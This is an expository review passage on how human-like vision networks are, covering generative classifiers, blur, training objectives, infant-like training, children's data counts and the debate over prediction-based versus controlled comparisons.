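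The networks may have learned human similarity partly from language. GPT-4o was trained on a vast amount of human writing, and SigLIP, the basis of the AligNet teacher, was trained on pictures with captions. People's words already group lizards with other animals. The AligNet students don't show whether pictures alone would be enough, because their training adjusted the whole network and not just a final transformation. The ViT that had placed lizards near plants may already have represented the difference but given it too little weight, or it may have learned the difference from the teacher. One could test this by leaving the original ViT unchanged, fitting a linear transformation to judgements about other animals and plants, and checking whether the lizards move closer to the animals.

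## Training experiments that change how human-like a network is

Most of the networks compared so far differ in several ways at once, so the comparisons can't show which difference matters. To find a cause, an experimenter has to change one part of the training and keep everything else the same, as AligNet did when it continued a network's training with artificial similarity judgements.

### Image generators as classifiers

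An ordinary classifier learns how probable each label is for a given picture. An image generator that takes text prompts learns roughly the reverse, how probable each picture is for a given text. By Bayes' rule, if all labels are equally likely beforehand, the most probable label for a picture is the one that makes the picture most probable.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used this rule to classify pictures with three generators that nobody had trained as classifiers. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, and the procedure for these was:

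1. Add random noise to the test picture.
2. Have the generator remove the noise, once for each label, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a cat".
3. Measure how far each result is from the original picture.
4. Repeat with different amounts of noise, and choose the label with the smallest weighted average distance.

The right prompt should give the smallest distance because it makes up for some of the information hidden by the noise. The third generator, Parti, computes the probability of a picture directly and is not a diffusion model. The researchers tested all three generators on the 17 sets of altered images from 2021.

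| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt per label | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per label | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training only | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

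The generators came closer than any earlier classifier to people's average shape bias of 96%, which seemed to support an old theory that people also see using an internal model of how images arise. But only Imagen made more human-like errors than CLIP. The generators' lead over CLIP in shape bias also depends on the prompts. They had one prompt per label, and when CLIP also had one, it was only 12 percentage points behind Parti.

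The last two rows come from a training experiment. Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training hides fine texture, so they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on photographs with similar noise added. Its shape bias rose to 78% when the test pictures were noisy too, although its accuracy fell and its errors became less like people's. The researchers concluded that diffusion-style training is a crucial factor. It can't be the only one, since Parti reached 92% without it. The researchers acknowledged that their models differ in size, training data, image resolution and language encoder.

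Generative training seems to have some effect of its own. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained generative and ordinary classifiers from scratch on the same images. In one test, they trained the classifiers on images of tissue samples from three hospitals and tested them on images from a fourth. The generative classifier was right 90.8% of the time, and the best ordinary one 78.3%. An ordinary classifier learns little more once a shortcut, such as one hospital's way of staining its slides, gives the right labels, whereas a generative model has to account for the whole image. However, the two kinds of classifier also had different architectures, and the study did not compare them with people.

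### Blurring the input

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, by Max Wolff and colleagues, offers a simpler explanation for Imagen's results. Imagen shrinks every picture from 224 to 64 pixels across before processing it, which removes fine detail. The researchers shrank the pictures for a large version of CLIP in the same way, or blurred them, without retraining the network.

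| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| CLIP, sharp pictures | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 pixels | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

Blurring favours shape because it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Suppose the pixel has weight ½ and its two neighbours ¼ each. A fine texture such as 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.5 everywhere and disappears. An edge such as 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 becomes a softer edge, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1.

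Blur should also make a network's errors more like people's because the optics of the eye blur every image slightly, and people are less sensitive to fine detail when they see a picture only briefly, as in these experiments. Wolff and colleagues used published measurements of human sensitivity to work out how much blur best imitates such a brief view. It was about the same amount that gave CLIP its highest kappa. A filter made directly from the sensitivity measurements gave a kappa of 0.365, almost as high. Earlier comparisons had therefore given the networks detail that the people could hardly see.

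Part of the rise in kappa may come only from the change in accuracy, because blurring lowered CLIP's accuracy to exactly the human level, and kappa can be higher when accuracies match. The researchers also chose the amount of blur on the same pictures that gave the reported result. But they did not choose the 64-pixel size this way, and shrinking the pictures produced most of the improvement.

The explanation works for Imagen but not for Stable Diffusion or Parti. Those two received pictures at 512 and 256 pixels, so resizing removed no detail, yet their shape biases were still above 90%. Their errors were no more human-like than CLIP's, so only Imagen's results supported the claim that generative models better account for human errors.

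Blurring the test pictures doesn't change CLIP's weights, so CLIP must already have been able to recognise the shapes. The sharp texture had led it to other answers.

### Eleven mixtures of two learning goals

To separate the learning goal from everything else, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained one architecture, a wide version of a ResNet, with different mixtures of labelling images and modelling them. They used a method that gets both from the same class scores. If f_y is the network's score for label y on image x, then

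p(y | x) = exp(f_y) ÷ Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

p(x) = Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) ÷ Z

The formula for p(y | x) is the usual softmax, which gives the probability of a label given the image. The formula for p(x) gives the probability of the image itself, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1.

In the earlier "bagel" example, the softmax gave the same probability for scores of 12 and 0 as for scores of 2 and −10. The formula for p(x) distinguishes these cases by making the image with the higher scores e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable as the other. A network can therefore, in principle, give a pattern a confident label and still rate it as very unlike a photograph.

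Training adjusts the network to make this combined objective as large as possible on average:

L = α × c × log p(x) + (1 − α) × log p(y | x)

The log p(y | x) term rewards the network for giving a photograph its correct label. The log p(x) term rewards it for rating real photographs as more probable than other images. The mixing coefficient α sets the balance between them, from 0 for labelling only to 1 for modelling images only, and c rescales the modelling term so that neither term dominates.

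Nobody can compute Z, because it covers every possible image, so training compares real photographs with artificial images instead. A program changes each artificial image in 20 small steps towards what the network currently rates as probable, adding a little noise at each step. It then adjusts the network to raise its total score for the real photographs and lower it for the artificial images.

Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 networks, with α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and repeated this for photographs, small images and rendered surfaces. They compared the networks with people in six ways.

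| What the researchers compared | Most human-like α |
|---|---|
| Which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original | 0.6 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| How people's labels for an ambiguous image are spread | 0.8 |
| Error consistency on the 17 sets of altered images | about 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape bias | about 0.5–0.6 |
| Which parts of a photograph matter for recognising the object | 0.3 |

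An intermediate mixture gave the best match in all six comparisons. Nine of the 11 mixtures are intermediate, so if each winner were picked at random, this would happen with a probability of (9/11)⁶, or about 30%. The gradual trends across the mixtures are better evidence, though most of them come from only two or three training runs per mixture.

Some of the comparisons were also unfair to the network with α = 1. Shape bias, error consistency and the spread of labels all depend on a network's label scores, and this network's scores are essentially random because it never learned any labels. The tests with patches and glossy surfaces treat both extremes more fairly because the researchers used the network's internal features, and an intermediate mixture still did best on both.

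Shape bias rose steadily as α increased, and the best mixed networks reached almost 0.7, compared with 0.96 for people. Chang Ortega and colleagues still place the best match at an intermediate α, apparently because they also take accuracy into account. They argue that shape bias rises because local texture is often enough to choose a label, whereas a probable image has to be coherent as a whole. In a further experiment that supports this, they changed images of the mixed cat-and-elephant type in small steps towards what the network rated as probable. Shape bias increased for networks with α of 0.3 or more and hardly changed at α = 0.

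The gloss results show that comparing networks with different architectures can be misleading. In 2021 Katherine Storrs and colleagues found that a generative network predicted people's gloss ratings better than a ResNet trained on labels, and took this as support for generative learning. When the architecture was the same, the network trained on labels predicted the ratings better than the purely generative one, and a network trained on an even mixture of the two tasks did better than both of the 2021 networks.

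These experiments show that the learning goal has an effect, but they don't establish a single most human-like balance, since the best α ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that tasks about categories need more labelling and tasks about the image itself need more modelling, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. For the photographs, the networks also took their input from a ready-made program that had learned to compress and reconstruct images. The program alone, tested as a control, did worse than the mixed networks, but even the "labelling only" network started from features learned by modelling images.

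### Training with an infant's eyesight

Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, while networks usually train on sharp photographs from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated 25 years of visual development in the course of one training run. They based the schedule on measurements of people of different ages and changed three things:

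- **Sharpness.** Each photograph is blurred at first, and the blur decreases with simulated age.
- **Colour.** Each photograph is a mixture of its grey and coloured versions, with the share of colour growing over time.
- **Contrast.** A program breaks the photograph down into wave patterns, from broad to fine, and deletes those too weak for an observer of that age to see. The strong patterns that remain mostly carry the overall structure of objects.

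The test pictures were always sharp. A ResNet-50 with standard training on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the infant-like schedule raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A version with stronger early limits reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the version with the strongest limits reached a shape bias of 0.90.

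Lu and colleagues then tried the ingredients separately, training one network for each combination.

| What develops during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard training) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Blurring the training pictures had little effect, although Wolff and colleagues found that blurring the test pictures had a large one. The two results are compatible because a network that sees sharp pictures later in training can still learn to use fine texture, which sharp test pictures contain.

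The network's shape bias also depended on the order of the simulated ages. It was lower when the researchers shuffled the ages, which gave the network the same range of limitations in random order. The usual explanation for such an effect is that early experience leaves a lasting preference for coarse structure.

A high shape bias would not be very convincing on its own, because the researchers tried up to 48 settings and picked three partly by that score. But the same settings also worked, without further adjustment, on other collections of photographs and in eight other architectures, both CNNs and vision transformers. The networks also did better on a test that had not guided the choice, in which the parts of a natural scene form a large abstract shape. The most shape-biased network named the shape in 36% of these pictures, which is far from reliable but higher than the 9% for the standard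 ResNet-50, 14% for one trained on repainted pictures and 15% for GPT-4o.

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, got a related result without labels. Their networks learned from object videos that went from grey to coloured and from blurred to sharp, and the networks became more robust to distorted images. Neither study reproduces what infants experience, because a baby doesn't look at a million unrelated photographs and nobody names the object in every view.

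### How many images children need

People might recognise distorted objects well simply because they have seen so much. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested this with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. They made the experiment a game about training as a spy or detective. Each picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, and the child then pointed to one of 16 icons. Some pictures had black and white speckles, some were warped, and some came from the earlier set of mixed images.

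Children aged four to six already did better on strongly distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet. The children made more mistakes than adults even on clean pictures, but distortion reduced their accuracy by about the same proportion as adults'. Many of their mistakes were on particular objects. For instance, they recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, while adults recognised 97%, but they were nearly as good as adults at recognising cars and aeroplanes. Their shape bias was 0.88, close to the adult level.

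Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images a child has seen. The estimate depends mostly on what counts as a new image. At 12 waking hours a day, a five-year-old has been awake for about 79 million seconds. Counting one new image a minute gives 1.3 million images, about the size of ImageNet. Counting every eye movement to a new point, at 2.56 a second, gives about 200 million.

The count for networks also depends on whether repeats are included, because training usually shows each photograph many times. SWAG, the most robust of the five networks tested, was trained on 7.2 billion images, counting repeats. Adolescents aged 13 to 15 were about equally robust after seeing at most 779 million. But BiT-M, which was trained on 14 million different photographs, roughly matched children of six or seven, who have seen about 13 million images at a rate of one every eight seconds. (The paper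 gives the rate here as one a second, which would make more than 100 million.) The claim that children need much less data therefore holds for the largest networks, but for others it depends on how images are counted.

The choice of pictures also favoured people, since the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. This can't easily explain why errors on distorted pictures matched more closely between people of different ages (average kappa 0.36) than between people and networks (0.13).

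Huber and colleagues discuss several possible reasons why children learn from less data than networks, but their comparison can't distinguish between them. Children see the same few objects many times from different sides and can touch them. They may also be born with useful assumptions about objects, or learn further from remembered images while dreaming. If the advantage comes from what children see, better data would give it to a network too, but innate assumptions might require a different design.

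### Architecture, data and the choice of test

These experiments suggest that the architecture of deep networks doesn't prevent them from relying on shape as people do. Lu and colleagues more than doubled the shape bias of a ResNet-50 without changing its design, and their training schedule also increased shape bias in every other architecture they tried. Training on several views likewise improved the matching of unfamiliar shapes. Changing the design can have surprisingly little effect. CORnet-S has feedback connections, yet it made nearly the same errors as a ResNet-50.

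Training data also made a large difference in *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 study. Two networks trained on an infant's visual experience were good at telling sizes apart and poor at telling colours apart, while networks trained on ImageNet or the web showed the opposite pattern.

Architecture may still matter for abilities that these studies did not test, such as sensitivity to the relations between an object's parts. It may also determine how much data a network needs. The controlled experiments used at most about 1.5 million photographs, and the effects they found could shrink or disappear in a model trained on billions of images.

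Shape bias is also a limited measure of how human-like a network is. Noise, blur, generative training and an infant-like schedule all raise it, so we can't tell from a high score whether a network has learned to use shape the way people do. We also learn little from the score about which objects the network treats as similar. Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, has a shape bias of 93%, but a 2024 study cited by Chang Ortega and colleagues found that latent diffusion models matched people's odd-one-out choices no better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers did.

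## What comparisons between people and networks can establish

A network can reach a high shape bias, and other human-like scores, without seeing as people do. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, make this problem a general objection to the claim that deep networks are the best available models of how people recognise objects.

### Prediction and controlled experiments

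Most of the support for that claim comes from what Bowers and colleagues call prediction-based experiments. Researchers show a varied set of images to people or monkeys and to networks, and score each network by how well it predicts the people's or monkeys' responses. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one property of the images, such as texture, and compare the results with and without the change. Bowers and colleagues argue that good predictions should be checked with controlled experiments, because a model can predict responses well and still work quite differently from the visual system that produced them. In an example they borrow from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two have almost nothing in common inside.

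Some of the same researchers built a network of this kind on purpose. They added a small patch of pixels to each training photograph, in a place that depended on its category, and the network learned to classify by the patches. They then compared the network with recordings from a part of the macaque brain involved in recognising objects. They correlated two lists of distances, as Singer and colleagues did for photos and drawings.

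A small example shows how such a network can score well. Suppose, in the monkey's responses, cats are 2 units from dogs and 8 from cars, and dogs are 6 from cars. If the patch is 1 cm from the left edge for cats, 2 cm for dogs and 5 cm for cars, the distances between the patches are 1, 4 and 3, exactly half as large. A network that registers only the patch would match the monkey perfectly. In the real experiment, the patch network with well-chosen positions matched the recordings about as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs.

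This result with patches takes deliberate design, but similar coincidences occur in ordinary photographs. Cats differ from cars in both shape and texture, so a network that relies on texture can produce distances between pictures similar to those of a person who relies on shape. Comparisons of similarity judgements have the same weakness, and flexible fitting can also make the wrong network seem the most human-like.

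A single score also leaves out information an experimenter needs to improve a model. Brain-Score, the public ranking mentioned earlier, uses the human answers to the 17 sets of altered images from 2021 but averages over them, so the score doesn't show the effect of a particular change, such as removing texture. Rankings also vary with the data. One network was in the top ten on one set of recordings from V1 and outside the top 110 on another.

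In one controlled experiment, people and networks learned categories of invented objects. Each category had its own shape and also another clue, such as a patch of a certain colour in a certain place. People learned the categories by shape and could not learn some of the other clues, while networks relied much more on the other clues than on shape. This was true even of a ResNet-50 that the researchers had trained to rely on shape before freezing 49 of its 50 layers. Bowers and colleagues take this as evidence that different training histories don't explain the difference in shape bias. At the least, it suggests that a shape bias from training may not carry over to new categories that offer an easier clue.

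Bowers and colleagues also object that the rankings leave out older psychological theories, such as Biederman's geons, which can't take photographs as input. In one study of unfamiliar 3D objects made of blocks, the best network predicted people's similarity judgements 64% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model that infers 3D shape by Bayesian reasoning reached 87%. But Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that psychological models typically can't identify objects in natural images.

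### Replies to Bowers and colleagues

Several of the commentaries that the journal published with the paper start from this limitation. Love and Mok argue that a model of object recognition should be able to recognise objects before researchers worry about whether it explains fine laboratory findings. DiCarlo and colleagues, who helped to create Brain-Score, add that theories built on a few hand-made stimuli cover almost none of the possible images.

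DiCarlo and colleagues also see no need to choose between prediction and experiment, since any psychological experiment can be added to the ranking as another test. They had already added Baker and Elder's test, which used silhouettes with the lower half flipped. Some networks came within the noise ceiling of the human data, so not all deep networks show the failure that Baker and Elder reported.

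Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues compare deep networks to a language in which researchers can state many theories, because a network can in principle carry out any computation. Each failure counts against one of these theories rather than deep networks in general, and often leads to a better theory, as the discovery of texture bias led to training methods that reduce it. This is a good answer to anyone who, like Piekniewski, infers from one network's failure that the whole approach is flawed. But by the same reasoning, one network's success doesn't count in favour of all deep networks, and researchers can only test claims about particular networks with particular training.

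Other commentators accept many of the failures but attribute them to the training. Hermann and colleagues compare networks to sponges because what they absorb depends on the task they are trained on. Texture seems to be enough for naming photographs, but an agent that has to sit on a chair needs to know its shape and position.

In Linsley and Serre's data, players of an online game marked the features that mattered for recognising the object in about a quarter of ImageNet's pictures. They mostly chose faces for animals, and wheels and headlights for cars. A vision transformer relied on background features such as grass to recognise a hare. The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the less the regions it relied on matched people's, but training on the human markings improved the match. This improvement shows that these networks can use the same regions as people, but not that they would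 learn to do so without the markings.

Kellman and colleagues agree with Bowers. They tried to teach networks simple relations, such as whether a dot is inside or outside a closed outline. The networks did better than chance on the training pictures but not on new displays.

A 2018 study compared distances between embeddings and concluded that networks trained on photographs represent line drawings in an abstract, human-like way. But when Kellman's group tested VGG-19 and AlexNet on outline drawings, neither network's first choice was ever correct. Kellman and colleagues suspect that the matching distances came from a coincidence in the images, as with the pixel patches. The two results could both be right, because a network can preserve the distances between objects while mislabeling the drawings, as in the earlier example with the cat and the teapot.

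In their reply to the commentaries, Bowers and colleagues agree that deep networks will be important for modelling human vision, but maintain that many claims about how closely networks match people are unjustified.

If the question is only which pictures a network treats as alike, a network that always agreed with people would share their similarity, however it worked inside. Two clocks that always agree likewise tell the same time, even if one runs on a battery and the other on a spring. But experimenters can test only some pictures. A battery and a spring run down at different times, so predicting whether the clocks will still agree next month requires knowing how they work. Controlled experiments are useful for the same reason, because they help to predict where a network and a person will disagree.

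### Performance and competence

A network's failures can mislead as easily as its successes. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who had worked on the study in which people guessed networks' labels, applied the linguistic distinction between competence and performance to comparisons between people and networks. Competence is a system's knowledge or capacity to represent things, and performance is what the system shows of this in a particular situation. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, a network may misname a picture because of the input's quality, the available answers or the task, even if it represents the object much as people do. Firestone recommends testing people under the network's limitations, testing networks under human limitations, and adapting the task to each.

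Funke and colleagues' checklist for fair comparisons has five points. Researchers should:

- make clear whether a claim is about what a system does or how it is built
- match the conditions for people and networks
- distinguish a mechanism that is enough for a task from one that the task requires
- test whether the mechanism also works on other kinds of data
- resist the assumption that a network must solve a task the human way

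An experiment by Funke and colleagues shows why a study needs more than one of these checks. Earlier researchers had suggested that feedback connections might be necessary for judging whether two shapes are the same. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections, to do this, so feedback was not necessary for that test. But Bowers and colleagues object that the test pictures were very similar to the training pictures. In a stricter experiment by two members of that group, networks trained on one style of shape failed on most other styles, although people find the task trivial without any training.

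Differences in test conditions can limit what some of the earlier results show about networks. When a network's response to a doodle is scored against ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the result depends on the answer format as well as the network's vision. It would be fairer to give both networks and people a choice between two labels, such as "cat" and "teapot". A person with unlimited time can keep checking an upturned wheelbarrow for familiar parts, so a network that processes the image once is better compared with a person who sees it only briefly. A video model that receives only a few frames may not get the information that people use, so its failure is weak evidence about its concepts.

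People can also use the distinction as an excuse, because they can blame almost any failure on the test. Anyone who claims that a network has a hidden ability should be able to change the test so that the ability appears. For example, GPT-4o recognized SpookyBench's hidden objects when their outlines were drawn in. Success after retraining part of a network, as Singer and colleagues did with VGG-16, is weaker evidence because the network may acquire the ability during retraining. The excuse doesn't work for metamers, because changing the answer format can't restore a difference that the network has discarded.

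### The number of possible images

The computer scientists Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu argued in 2018 that no data set can be large enough to represent the images a vision system may have to process, because the properties of a scene combine in too many ways. Suppose pictures of one cat vary in only ten ways, such as viewing angle, distance, lighting and what stands in front of the cat, and each can take 20 values. There would then be 20¹⁰ possible pictures, or about 10 trillion. That is about 1,400 times the 7.2 billion images, counting repeats, used to train SWAG, one of the networks in the comparison with children.

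Yuille and Liu described a photo of a monkey in a jungle. When researchers added a guitar, a network mistook the monkey for a person, presumably because people are more likely than monkeys to hold guitars. Test pictures from the same source as the training pictures lack most of the combinations of objects that the training pictures lack, so a high score on them is little evidence of how a network handles those combinations. Yuille and Liu therefore wanted tests that look for the combinations on which a system fails.

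Even billions of web images cannot show every combination of properties, but a learner doesn't need to see them all if it can learn each property separately. With ten properties of 20 settings each, it would have only 200 settings to learn. There is some evidence that networks can do this. Kempf and colleagues' CLIP models recognised some sketches of things they had seen only in other kinds of pictures, and the best models in *LAION-C* did better than the average person on distortions that hardly exist online.

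This ability has limits. If the same CLIP models had not seen doodles of a class, they almost never recognised a doodle of that class. Bowers and colleagues describe an even simpler failure in networks trained to reproduce pictures. These networks could not reproduce a square on the right, although they had seen squares elsewhere in the picture and other shapes on the right.

Combinations would remain hard even for a network that treated each property separately. If accuracies multiplied over ten changes, as Abbas and Deny found for two, a network that was right 95% of the time after any single change would be right only about 60% of the time after all ten. With 99% accuracy on each change, it would be right about 90% of the time. Large training sets can therefore help a great deal with combinations they don't contain, just by making a network slightly better at handling each change.

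### Experience on both sides

Comparisons often leave out how much training people have had. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, blames a bias called "anthropofabulation", which means judging animals or machines against an inflated view of human ability. In research on apes, this bias led experimenters to overlook unequal conditions. Some tested children while they sat on the lap of someone they knew, but tested chimpanzees with a stranger on the other side of Plexiglas.

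Critics of deep learning often say that people can learn from a single example, while networks need millions. Buckner replies that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets far more than one example. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images a second, so ten minutes would give the infant at least 6,000 views of the toy from many sides. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming. Buckner concludes that it might be fair to count the ten minutes as tens of thousands of examples.

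At ten images a second, a five-year-old would have seen nearly 800 million, about four times the highest estimate mentioned earlier. Most would be almost identical to the one before, so the figure is hardly comparable with a count of separate photographs. But counting the whole encounter with the toy as one example is no better.

The same argument applies to adults who recognise a doodle of a cat. They have years of experience with objects and pictures that ResNet-50 lacked, so its failure may come from its training as much as from its design. Hochberg and Brooks's child is evidence against this explanation because he recognised drawings after seeing almost no pictures, although his experience with objects might explain how he did so. The explanation is also weaker for newer models, which have seen far more drawings than any person has. If they fail on a sketch, a lack of pictures is unlikely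 to be the reason.

### No similarity, or a different one?

If a network still fails after the experimenters have made the test as fair as they can, it might have no notion of similarity, or it might have one that differs from people's. In the weakest sense, every network has a notion of similarity, because there is always some distance between two of its embeddings, even if its weights are random. No pattern of failures can show that a network lacks a notion of similarity in this sense.

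A more useful kind of similarity has to help with new cases, and a network can lack it. Bowers and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks learned to sort about a million images of random static into 1,000 randomly assigned categories. Images in the same category had nothing in common, so what the networks learned could not help them classify a new one. But a network that correctly names new photographs of cats must treat them as similar, in some useful way, to those it was trained on. If it then fails on doodles, that can show only that its kind of similarity differs from people's. This fits Piekniewski's own conclusion that people and networks generalise in different directions.

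Re-weighting experiments and metamers help to tell whether a network gives a distinction less importance than people do or doesn't make it at all.

A network that judges similarity differently from people isn't always worse. Goodman objected that any two things are alike in some respect, which leaves no neutral standard for choosing between kinds of similarity. Buckner asks why a network should use only the features that people notice, when some of the patterns behind adversarial images predict the labels of natural photographs well. For some tasks there may be no reason to. But a model of human vision has to match people, and so does a car that reads road signs. If a small sticker makes the car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, it doesn't matter how well the misleading pattern predicts the labels of other photographs.

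In a more demanding sense, having a "notion of similarity" means being able to say in what respect two things are alike, switch to another respect when asked, and distinguish looking like a cat from being one, as people can. Like Zhou and Firestone, Buckner suggests that networks may capture how things look to people without yet being able to distinguish looking like something from being it. A classifier's mistakes on doodles don't show whether it can make this distinction. Chat models can answer both what a doodle looks like and what it is, so experimenters can test them on the distinction directly.
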